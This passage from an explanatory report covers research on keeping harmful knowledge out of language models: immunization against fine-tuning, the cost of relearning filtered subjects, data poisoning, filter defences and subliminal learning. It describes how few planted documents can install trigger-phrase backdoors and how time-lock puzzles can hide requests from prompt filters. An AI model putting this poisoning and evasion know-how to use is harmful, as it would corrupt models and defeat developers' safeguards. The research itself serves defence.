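The software also has to apply the mask correctly. Large training runs often add up gradients from several small batches before making one update. Roland and colleagues warn that if these batches should change different parts of the network, their gradients can mix, and the software cannot separate them afterwards. They prevented this by freezing the parts that each batch should not change while the software processed it.

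Even a perfect mask would not make the remaining model ignorant of the subject, because that part of the network still learns from every related document the developer chose to keep. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily. A developer therefore has to test the model after the deletion, as with filtering. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

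## Making a finished model hard to retrain on harmful data

Developers use filters, labels and gradient masks while training a model. After training, what the model can learn depends on who can update its parameters. If nobody can, it learns nothing more, however harmful or persuasive the text people show it.

A model with frozen parameters can still use what is in its prompt. A company can save notes from one conversation and add them to the next prompt, so the model appears to remember. Deleting the notes removes everything the model gained from them.

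A company can freeze a model's parameters only if it keeps them private. Some companies that do so sell fine-tuning as a service, training a private version of the model on examples that customers upload. The company can check these examples, but it may miss a few harmful ones among thousands of ordinary ones. For both published models and these services, researchers have tried to change the model before release so that harmful fine-tuning is slow or fails, an approach they call immunization.

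### Four conditions for immunization

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) proposes four conditions for an immunized model: resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability.

Resistance describes how well a model withstands training on harmful data. The developer picks a measure of harm, such as a toxicity classifier's score, and sets a highest acceptable value. Resistance is strong if the model stays within this limit however long someone trains it, and weak if passing the limit takes at least a certain number of steps. For example, if an ordinary model passes the limit after 50 steps and an immunized one after 5,000, the immunized model has weak resistance. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker's budget. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 10,000 steps also showed weak resistance.

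Stability means the immunized model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks. It should also be no easier to manipulate through its prompt.

Generalisation means that the resistance holds for harmful examples the developer has never seen. This matters because attackers will use their own examples. The easier way to test it is to fine-tune the model on new examples of the same kind as those used to immunise it. A harder test might be to immunise a model with toxic text and then fine-tune it on answers to harmful questions.

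Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning takes about as many steps as it did before the protection was added. This condition is optional, because a model that cannot learn anything new is still protected. But people publish parameters largely so that others can adapt them, and if a protection blocked harmless training, many users would have an innocent reason to remove it.

The paper suggests that cryptography might provide strong resistance by making the parameters impossible to change without authorisation. Most immunization research has aimed for weak resistance.

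### Slowing training with a badly scaled loss

One approach changes the shape of the harmful task's loss so that training has to take very small steps. Take a model with two parameters, x and y, whose best values are both 0:

loss = (a × x² + y²) ÷ 2

The number a is the loss's curvature along x divided by its curvature along y. If a is greater than 1, it is also the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Each training step multiplies x by 1 − (step size × a) and y by 1 − step size.

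With a condition number of 10, the best fixed step size is 2 ÷ 11. Each step then brings both parameters 18 per cent closer to 0, and it takes about 23 steps to cut the error, meaning the distance from the best values, to a hundredth. With a condition number of 1,000, the same step size would make x about 181 times larger at every step. The best fixed step size is now 2 ÷ 1,001, which removes only 0.2 per cent of the error per step, so the same improvement takes about 2,300 steps. In general:

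steps for a hundredfold improvement = ln 100 ÷ ln((condition number + 1) ÷ (condition number − 1))

However, this slowness depends on the units. If we measure x in units √1,000 times smaller, the loss curves equally in both directions, the condition number is 1, and a single step of size 1 reaches the best values. Newton's method, which uses the curvature to choose each step, makes this correction automatically. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that a guarantee based on ordinary gradient methods may fail against Newton's method. The exact method is impractical for a large network because it needs a curvature value for every pair of parameters, but some optimisers approximate it. The protection therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

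Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this idea to immunize image classifiers. They assumed that an attacker trains only a new final layer. During immunization, one penalty raises the harmful task's condition number and another lowers the original task's. The ordinary loss preserves performance on the original task.

This works only if the harmful and useful data differ in their main patterns. Zheng and colleagues show for linear models that if those patterns align perfectly, no network can make one task badly scaled and the other well scaled. This could be a problem for closely related subjects, such as dangerous virology and ordinary biology.

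The larger experiments used recognising car models as a substitute for the harmful task. For a vision transformer, a common type of image network, immunization multiplied the condition number for that task by 7.9, and accuracy on the original task rose slightly, from 81.78 to 82.79 per cent. For ResNet18, a smaller network of a different type, the condition number rose only 2.4 times and accuracy fell from 68.24 to 62.36 per cent. In the two-parameter example, the number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to the condition number when that number is large, so even the better result would mean only about eight times as much training.

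### Why a large condition number may not protect a model

The usual formula for slow training gives an upper limit on the error that remains after a given number of steps. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the actual error can fall much faster than this limit.

In the two-parameter example, with a condition number of 1,000 and both parameters starting at 1, the loss is 500.5. One step of size 0.001 moves x to 0 and y to 0.999, which cuts the loss by 99.9 per cent, to about 0.5. Bringing y close to 0 would take thousands more steps. But if the harmful behaviour depends mostly on x, the model learns it with hardly any delay, despite the large condition number.

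Nguyen and colleagues therefore also try to place the released model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but almost flat. At each round of immunization, the software makes a small trial step in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, then penalises the model for the improvement. For a small step:

fall in harmful loss ≈ length of step × length of gradient

Reducing the improvement therefore makes the gradient smaller, and an attacker's first steps achieve less. The method, BECON, also raises an estimate of the condition number. This estimate is based on the gradients of small groups of examples, which makes the method practical for language models. Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON protected language models against harmful fine-tuning while mostly preserving their usefulness and their ability to learn harmless tasks. One of their tests mixed harmful examples into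 ordinary customer data. But the trial step only measures the loss close to the released parameters, so the method doesn't guarantee anything about parameters further away.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general limit. The paper introduces SpecDef, a method that increases the curvature of the loss without changing the model's answers. This slowed training, even with some optimisers that take curvature into account, as long as nobody was trying to get around it. But the researchers proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training for a broad class of such methods, including SpecDef, and the only drawback is a larger model. They think these methods could help prevent accidental misuse, but conclude that stopping a determined attacker will take something other than slower training.

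Rosati and colleagues also tested nine earlier protections, including RMU, on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The protected models first scored between 20 and 34 per cent on WMDP-Bio, the test of biological knowledge used in the filtering experiments. At one of the middle step sizes tested, fine-tuning raised every model above 60 per cent, after an average of 23 to 70 steps depending on the model.

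### Fine-tuning that the developer did not expect

Immunization methods usually simulate an attacker and train the model to withstand it. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the real fine-tuning differs from the simulation. They tested four methods, including the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues, on image generators and image classifiers, and ran further tests of one method on language models. For the image generators, they used imitation of five artists' styles as a stand-in for harmful behaviour.

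Changing the harmful examples, the fine-tuning method, or the starting parameters, one at a time, substantially weakened the protection. In many cases the immunized model learned the unwanted skill nearly as well as an unprotected one, and in some cases it learned at least as fast.

Earlier tests had been more encouraging. One method's protection carried over between two ways of fine-tuning an image generator, and another was designed to last for thousands of steps. Li and colleagues argue that these tests were too similar to the settings the developers had prepared for. Of the four conditions, the methods had shown resistance but little generalisation.

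### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

A developer can start building resistance earlier, while still training the model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that makes a model worse at the forget domain. That domain was medicine, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

DETER removes the most medical documents from an educational web dataset, up to 20 per cent of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which raises the model's loss on them. An ordinary filter gives a removed document a weight of 0 in the update rule, whereas DETER gives some of them a negative weight.

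The researchers measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning this took, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
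| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, undoing DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone, and DETER's advantage grew with model size. But undoing it took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the number used to pretrain that model.

How well a model predicts medical papers is an imperfect measure of how much medicine it knows. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning past this point, the two largest DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered models. By the end, the models with token filtering did about as badly.

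The method also somewhat worsened performance on other subjects. At the largest model size, the loss on general academic questions was 0.16 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.03 higher for document filtering. On biology questions, the increases were 0.59 and 0.44. Starting the suppression after 60 per cent of pretraining made the models harder to fine-tune on medicine, but at 521 million parameters it harmed performance on biology more than starting at the beginning did.

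One experiment shows why developers shouldn't judge a model's resistance to retraining by how badly it performs before fine-tuning. When the ordinary and suppression steps shared the running averages of past gradients that many optimisers keep, the smallest model's loss on medical papers ended up 10.99 above the unfiltered model's. With separate averages, it was only 0.47 above. But nearly all of the larger gap disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and both versions took about the same amount of fine-tuning to undo.

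Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting and used weaker suppression at the largest size, so the trend with size is uncertain. They also don't know whether it would hold for larger models or for subjects that are actually dangerous.

### The cost of undoing a filter in protein models

Some of the clearest estimates of how much money relearning costs are for protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. They help biologists predict how proteins behave, but they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4 per cent of biological AI models other than large language models have any safeguard.

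Two well-known biology models were trained without some viral data. Evo 2, which learns from genomes, was trained without those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins, which made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but changed little for other proteins. Black and colleagues later improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on excluded genomes, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

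*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, makes this comparison with an older design called ESM-2. The team trained filtered and unfiltered models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They compared four filters, listed in the table from strictest to least strict.

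| Tier | What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team used two narrower tiers, covering listed pathogens and influenza A, only for testing. It trained the largest model only on the unfiltered data and the data left by the two strictest filters.

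Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got larger.

The same pattern appeared when the models ranked mutations by their likely effects. Each model's score was the rank correlation between its rankings and laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231.

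The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the decline in the ability to predict hidden amino acids, probably because the unfiltered model was best at them. For some other virus families, the filter made almost no difference to the mutation rankings.

Removing more data also brought diminishing returns. In models with 650 million parameters, the strictest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest one but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

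The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The table gives the cost of restoring the ability to predict hidden amino acids. The costs for the smaller models are calculated from the reported computation at the same hourly price.

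| Parameters | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 35 million | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they needed more tokens to catch up. Each token also takes more computation in a larger model. Recovery therefore took a growing share of the original training as models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank in models trained on text. If the trend in protein models continued, the computation needed for recovery could become a serious obstacle at much larger sizes.

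The study has several limitations. The team trained one model for each setting and stopped after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. They tested only one kind of fine-tuning, and a more efficient method may exist. Their tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not how much it would help someone cause harm.

### Under $100 for a larger language model

The same study estimates that undoing the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100. This assumes that their 17 hours of fine-tuning on two H200 chips covered four runs, so one run takes about 10 chip-hours and costs about $50. If the 17 hours covered only one run, that run would cost $170 at the same price per chip-hour. The filtered models also hadn't fully relearned the filtered material when the fine-tuning ended, so full recovery might take longer.

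The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data, which can cost far more than the computing, as it did for WMDP. Getting data is less of an obstacle for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a language model, which not everyone does. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models, so attackers' lack of skill may protect these models less in future. It argues that when the data and the model are both public, leaving data out of training slows or deters people but does not block them.

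### Retraining from scratch

No protection can make a subject more expensive to learn than it would be in a completely new model. Someone with enough data and computing power can ignore the released parameters and start again, so:

relearning cost ≤ cost of data + cost of training a new model

This is why *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* and Rosati and colleagues both leave out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. The immunization paper suggests governments could deal with them better by regulating access to computing power.

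By a rough calculation, current protections are far from this limit. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Under the protein study's assumptions about price and efficiency, the computing for one pretraining run would cost about $19,000 for its largest model and about $75,000 for O'Brien and colleagues' model, which was trained on 550 billion tokens. In both cases, the estimated computing cost of undoing the filter is less than 1 per cent of the cost of starting again.

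Each measured relearning cost also applies only to a method that somebody has tried. To show that a model is protected, a developer would have to show that no cheaper method exists, and Rosati and colleagues found no such guarantee for any earlier way of resisting fine-tuning. Saying that a model with public parameters "cannot learn" harmful data can therefore mean at most that teaching it would cost at least a certain amount, and that amount will fall as computing gets cheaper.

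Restricting the data could make both fine-tuning and retraining harder. In the protein study, models with 650 million parameters became worse mainly at the virus families missing from their training data, and learning from other families did not readily make up for the loss. The researchers therefore suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data, or to the models themselves, as well as filtering.

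## Bad documents that get past a filter

So far, most of the bad documents have been on the web for ordinary reasons. But people can also publish documents to change what a model learns, which researchers call data poisoning. A filter then has to catch text whose author wants it to get through.

A filter that misses a small share of documents may be good enough for a broad subject. If it removes 95 per cent of the documents about a branch of virology, the model will probably learn much less about it. But a model can learn a simple habit from a few hundred documents, and a filter that misses 5 per cent of the documents that teach the habit may let that many through.

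### 250 documents in a growing corpus

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The researchers trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

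With 250 documents, models of all four sizes learned the behaviour. The phrase raised the perplexity of their text by more than 200, and text is already noticeably broken at a rise of 50. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

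Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a certain phrase. The training needed 50 to 90 planted examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the phrase, so it does little to counteract the planted documents. Similarly, little counteracted the 9-metre river reading when it had its own parameter. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

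Giving doubtful text less weight may therefore raise the number of planted documents needed without preventing the attack. In another fine-tuning experiment, cutting the step size to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80 per cent success only from 20 to 90. This is indirect evidence about example weights, because the smaller step size applied to clean examples too.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents to plant. The largest model was also far smaller than today's most capable ones (Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters). Further training on clean data weakened the planted behaviours, and the team did not test whether they would survive the full training that turns a model into an assistant. Later evidence on this is mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned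 through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect from its larger models, while *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted behaviour could survive further training on clean data.

### How many planted documents a filter must catch

Suppose that 250 surviving documents are enough. The number that someone has to plant then depends on the filter's recall:

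planted documents needed = 250 ÷ (1 − recall)

| Recall | Planted documents needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 95% | 5,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

A filter that catches 95 per cent of planted documents therefore fails if there are 5,000 of them, because 250 get through. It would have to catch more than 98 per cent to leave fewer than 100, the number that was too small in the experiment. A stricter threshold might achieve this, but it would probably remove more harmless documents than the 5 million lost in the earlier example.

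This calculation assumes that the filter catches planted documents at the same rate as other bad documents. It may catch planted documents less often, because anyone can test a document against a public filter before publishing it.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text left in public comment sections would reach a training set. They inserted test comments into stored copies of web pages instead of posting on real sites, then ran the pages through the public pipeline behind Olmo 3. About 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

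0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13 per cent

At that rate, someone would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. That is a lot of work for a person, but Graf and colleagues consider it feasible with automated posting. The estimated rate may be too high, since some sites have protections against automated posting that stored pages don't reveal.

The quality filters barely distinguished planted text from ordinary text. They removed 94.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments and 92.8 per cent of the pages with their original comments. These filters discard most pages of any kind.

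Other planted text may get past a filter more easily than ordinary text does. Some opponents of AI run services that feed web crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from one such service and had three people check a sample of 322. They found false facts, broken logic or similar errors in 68 per cent of the sample.

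A public pipeline for filtering code kept 93.6 per cent of the service's code, compared with 95 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Filtering barely changed the share of checked programs that had errors. For text, the DCLM quality classifier passed 42.6 per cent of the service's output and 11.2 per cent of real English web pages. Much of the output reads like technical documentation, and quality classifiers often give formal writing higher scores.

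The complete DCLM pipeline let through only 0.1 per cent of this text. But it also let through only 0.2 per cent of genuine technical documentation, so it was rejecting the text for its format rather than its errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested three published sets of poisoned data against clean versions of the same documents. The pass rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

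### The limit on malicious examples

Researchers studied malicious training data long before large language models existed. In 1993, Kearns and Li published a limit on how much of it any method can tolerate when learning to sort things into two classes. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains, a method that must keep its error rate down to e can succeed only if the share of malicious examples is below:

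e ÷ (1 + e)

For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9.1 per cent.

Suppose a program learns which berries are poisonous from 1,000 correct examples, made up of 900 blue berries labelled "safe" and 100 red berries labelled "poisonous". Somebody then adds 100 red berries labelled "safe", which make up 9.1 per cent of the resulting 1,100 examples.

The program now has 100 red berries with each label. It would have the same data if red berries were safe and the malicious examples were the ones labelled "poisonous". The data therefore can't show which label is right, and a wrong guess means an error on every red berry, or 10 per cent of all berries. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* notes that the limit holds however many examples there are. With ten times as many examples and the same share of malicious ones, the two labels would still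 be tied.

The limit applies to programs that always give the same answer for the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a program that can answer at random needs to make only half as many errors. In this example, it could call red berries poisonous half the time and be wrong about 5 per cent of all berries. If the program is allowed to be wrong 10 per cent of the time, the limit on malicious examples rises from 9.1 to about 16.7 per cent.

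Kearns and Li's theorem is about the average error over ordinary inputs, and a planted behaviour affects only rare ones. By this measure, a program can tolerate several per cent of malicious examples, even though 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens can plant a behaviour in a language model. Suppose the phrase that triggers gibberish appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. Even if the model fails every time, this adds only 0.0001 percentage points to its average error, but the person who planted the behaviour can still trigger it whenever they use the phrase.

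### Removing outliers

One defence is to delete training examples that look unlike the rest. For instance, software can convert each example into an embedding, measure its distance from the average embedding, and remove the most distant 2 per cent of examples.

Deleting values outside a fixed range can limit how far planted examples move an average. Suppose the software deletes every river reading outside the range from 0 to 2 metres, and planted readings make up 1 per cent of those that remain. They can shift the average of the genuine readings by at most 1 per cent of 2 metres, or 2 centimetres. But the software may still miss planted examples that look ordinary, and the model may still behave badly on a rare input. The software would also delete a genuine 9-metre reading taken during a flood.

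*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several detectors on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples mixed with 100 planted ones. Most versions of the detectors found none of the planted examples, and the best found 40 per cent. The planted examples looked like normal questions and answers, so there was little for a detector to pick up.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results with a filter for multimodal data, such as images with captions. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples, and never less than 90 per cent, compared with an average of 46.9 per cent for the next best filter. The *TraceGuard* filter also removed an average of 5.4 per cent of the clean examples, which would be about 27 million documents in a corpus of 500 million. If somebody planted about 15,600 poisoned documents, 250 would still get through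 at the filter's average catch rate.

### Voting between separately trained models

Another defence can guarantee that planted documents won't change a particular answer, whatever they contain. The developer assigns each training document to a group, using a rule that depends only on that document. They train a separate model on each group, ask all the models the same question, and use the most common answer. Each planted document is in only one group, so it can change at most one model's answer.

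Suppose 700 of 1,000 models answer "poisonous" and 300 answer "safe". Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two, so 199 planted documents could reduce the result to 501 against 499, but not reverse it. In general, the answer is certain not to change if:

number of planted documents < (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

Researchers call this a certified defence because the guarantee follows from the arithmetic and holds even if nobody recognises the planted documents. It guarantees only that those documents did not change the answer. The models may still all be wrong because of an accidental error in the rest of the data.

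This defense is very demanding for language models. Protecting an answer against 250 planted documents takes at least 501 models, and 501 are enough only if they all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens behind Souly and colleagues' largest model into 501 groups would leave about 519 million tokens in each. At 20 tokens per parameter, each group could train a model of about 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion in the original. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

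Earlier filtering can also break the guarantee. If a pipeline keeps the top-scoring 10 per cent of all pages, a planted page can push another page out of the dataset and so affect two groups. To preserve the guarantee, the filter would have to judge each page independently, for example with a fixed threshold.

### Checking where documents came from

In a provenance check, a developer uses a document's source and history to decide whether to trust it. Suppose the developer approves a page and stores its hash, a short code calculated from the page's contents. If the hash still matches when training starts, the page is almost certainly unchanged.

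Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content, so the content can change after the list is made. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that somebody could have changed 0.01 per cent of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired web domains. A hash check would detect such changes, but it would also reject a page whose owner had only corrected a spelling mistake, and it can't show whether the original page was trustworthy.

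Developers can also block sources known to publish bad data, though this misses sites that nobody has reported. In web archives from the first half of 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve deliberately wrong or meaningless text to crawlers. They also found one page from such a site in FineWeb. Reddit users had identified all three sites, so a developer could have excluded them by address without evaluating any of the text.

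A trusted site can also carry planted text, particularly if it lets strangers post. A few bad comments among thousands of good pages would barely change a trust score for the whole site. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, removing comments during text extraction or giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account. Removing comments would also lose useful ones, such as a reader's correction to the brake instructions.

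### A theorem about prompts and answers

Because some bad documents will probably get through, developers also filter the prompts and answers of finished models. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

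The proof relies on a standard cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes little computation to lock but a set amount to open. If someone hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, a model that does enough computation can read the request and follow it. A filter that does much less computation can't open the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

Their theorem about answers also uses these puzzles. For any language model, they construct a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these answers from the first model's, even if the filter runs longer than the model does.

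Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist. They prove that some models are impossible to filter in this way, but they don't prove this for every model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed models may behave in contrived ways, but argue that such theoretical weaknesses have often led to real attacks.

Both theorems concern the prompts and answers of a finished model, not what a model learns from its training data. The two cases are somewhat similar because a data filter, like a prompt filter, is usually much smaller than the model it protects. But a developer can spend weeks checking a suspicious document before training, whereas a prompt filter has to run while the user waits.

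## Harmful behaviour learned from data that looks harmless

Planted documents reach a model because a filter misses them. But a model can also behave badly when the filter classifies every document correctly, because models sometimes learn unwanted behaviour from text or pictures that contain nothing harmful. The strangest cases come from distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another, often to make a smaller or cheaper model.

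### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from text unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. The main experiments used a fine-tuning service for OpenAI's models that is no longer available, so *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the work with models anyone can download.

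The experiment starts with a "teacher", a model whose prompt includes sentences such as "You love owls." The researchers had the teacher continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a correctly formatted list, which also removed any mention of the animal, and kept 10,000 lists. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on these lists. For comparison, they trained a second student on lists from a model that also had no owl prompt.

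The researchers then asked both students for their favourites. The largest effects came from teachers with a preference for a politician. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, against about 0.06 per cent for the comparison student. Students of such teachers also refused fewer questions about politicians, although the lists contained only numbers.

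A content filter has almost nothing to detect here. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from the comparison lists, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The effect was uneven, though. Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison student did. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers did, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with either.

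A student can also pick up a trait that nobody gave the teacher. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities or animals and measured how much each possible answer gained in the student. In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". A developer who tests only for the teacher's trait may miss what the student learned.

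### Why numbers can carry a preference

The original study included a proof, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

A model with two parameters shows why. Let a and b be how far its parameters have moved from their starting values. Suppose the model's score for the word "owl" is 3a + b and its score for the number 87 is a + 2b. One step of size 0.1 that trains the teacher to prefer owls sets a to 0.3 and b to 0.1. This raises the teacher's score for "owl" to 1, but also raises its score for 87 to 0.5, because both scores depend on the same parameters.

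The student starts with a and b at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's score for 87. If the loss is half the squared gap, as with the river gauge, a step of size 0.1 sets a to 0.05 and b to 0.1. The student's owl score is now 0.25, though it has trained only on a number. In general:

change in owl score = teacher's step size × student's step size × (owl gradient · number gradient)²

The two scores have gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2), whose dot product is 5, so the student's owl score changes by 0.1 × 0.1 × 5², or 0.25. A square is never negative, so a small step on the teacher's numbers can't lower that score.

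This fails if the student starts from different parameters, because its gradients also differ. Suppose another model's score for 87 is a − 4b. The same step towards the teacher's score sets a to 0.05 and b to −0.2, which lowers the owl score by 0.05.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof applies only near the shared starting point and doesn't cover a whole training run. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), most studies give the teacher its trait through a prompt or by changing its internal activity, without fine-tuning it. Such a teacher has exactly the same parameters as the student, so the proof also doesn't explain what the student is moving towards.

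### The steering-vector explanation

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that when a teacher model is prompted with "You love cats", the prompt acts much like a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They argue that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activity because this helps it predict the numbers the teacher generates.

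To test this, the researchers measured how the prompt changed the teacher's average activity and how fine-tuning changed the student's. These two changes, expressed as vectors, pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the student's vector to a copy of the model that had not been fine-tuned also produced the preference.

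The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn a preference only when adding the teacher's vector changed the model's answers. For four animals, the vector had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences.

It may also explain why the models need to be related. Adding a vector to a model changes the meaning of what it writes, but also causes arbitrary changes specific to that model, such as making some numbers more likely. The filter removes the meaningful changes and leaves the arbitrary ones, which an unrelated model would connect with something else or with nothing. Undoing the student's change along the vector removed more than half of the learned behaviour but not all of it, and Blank and colleagues don't claim to have explained the whole effect.

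### Is it an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small addition to each table of parameters and leaving the table unchanged. The addition is the product of two narrow tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

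In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and strongest in between. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters (full fine-tuning). Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tested.

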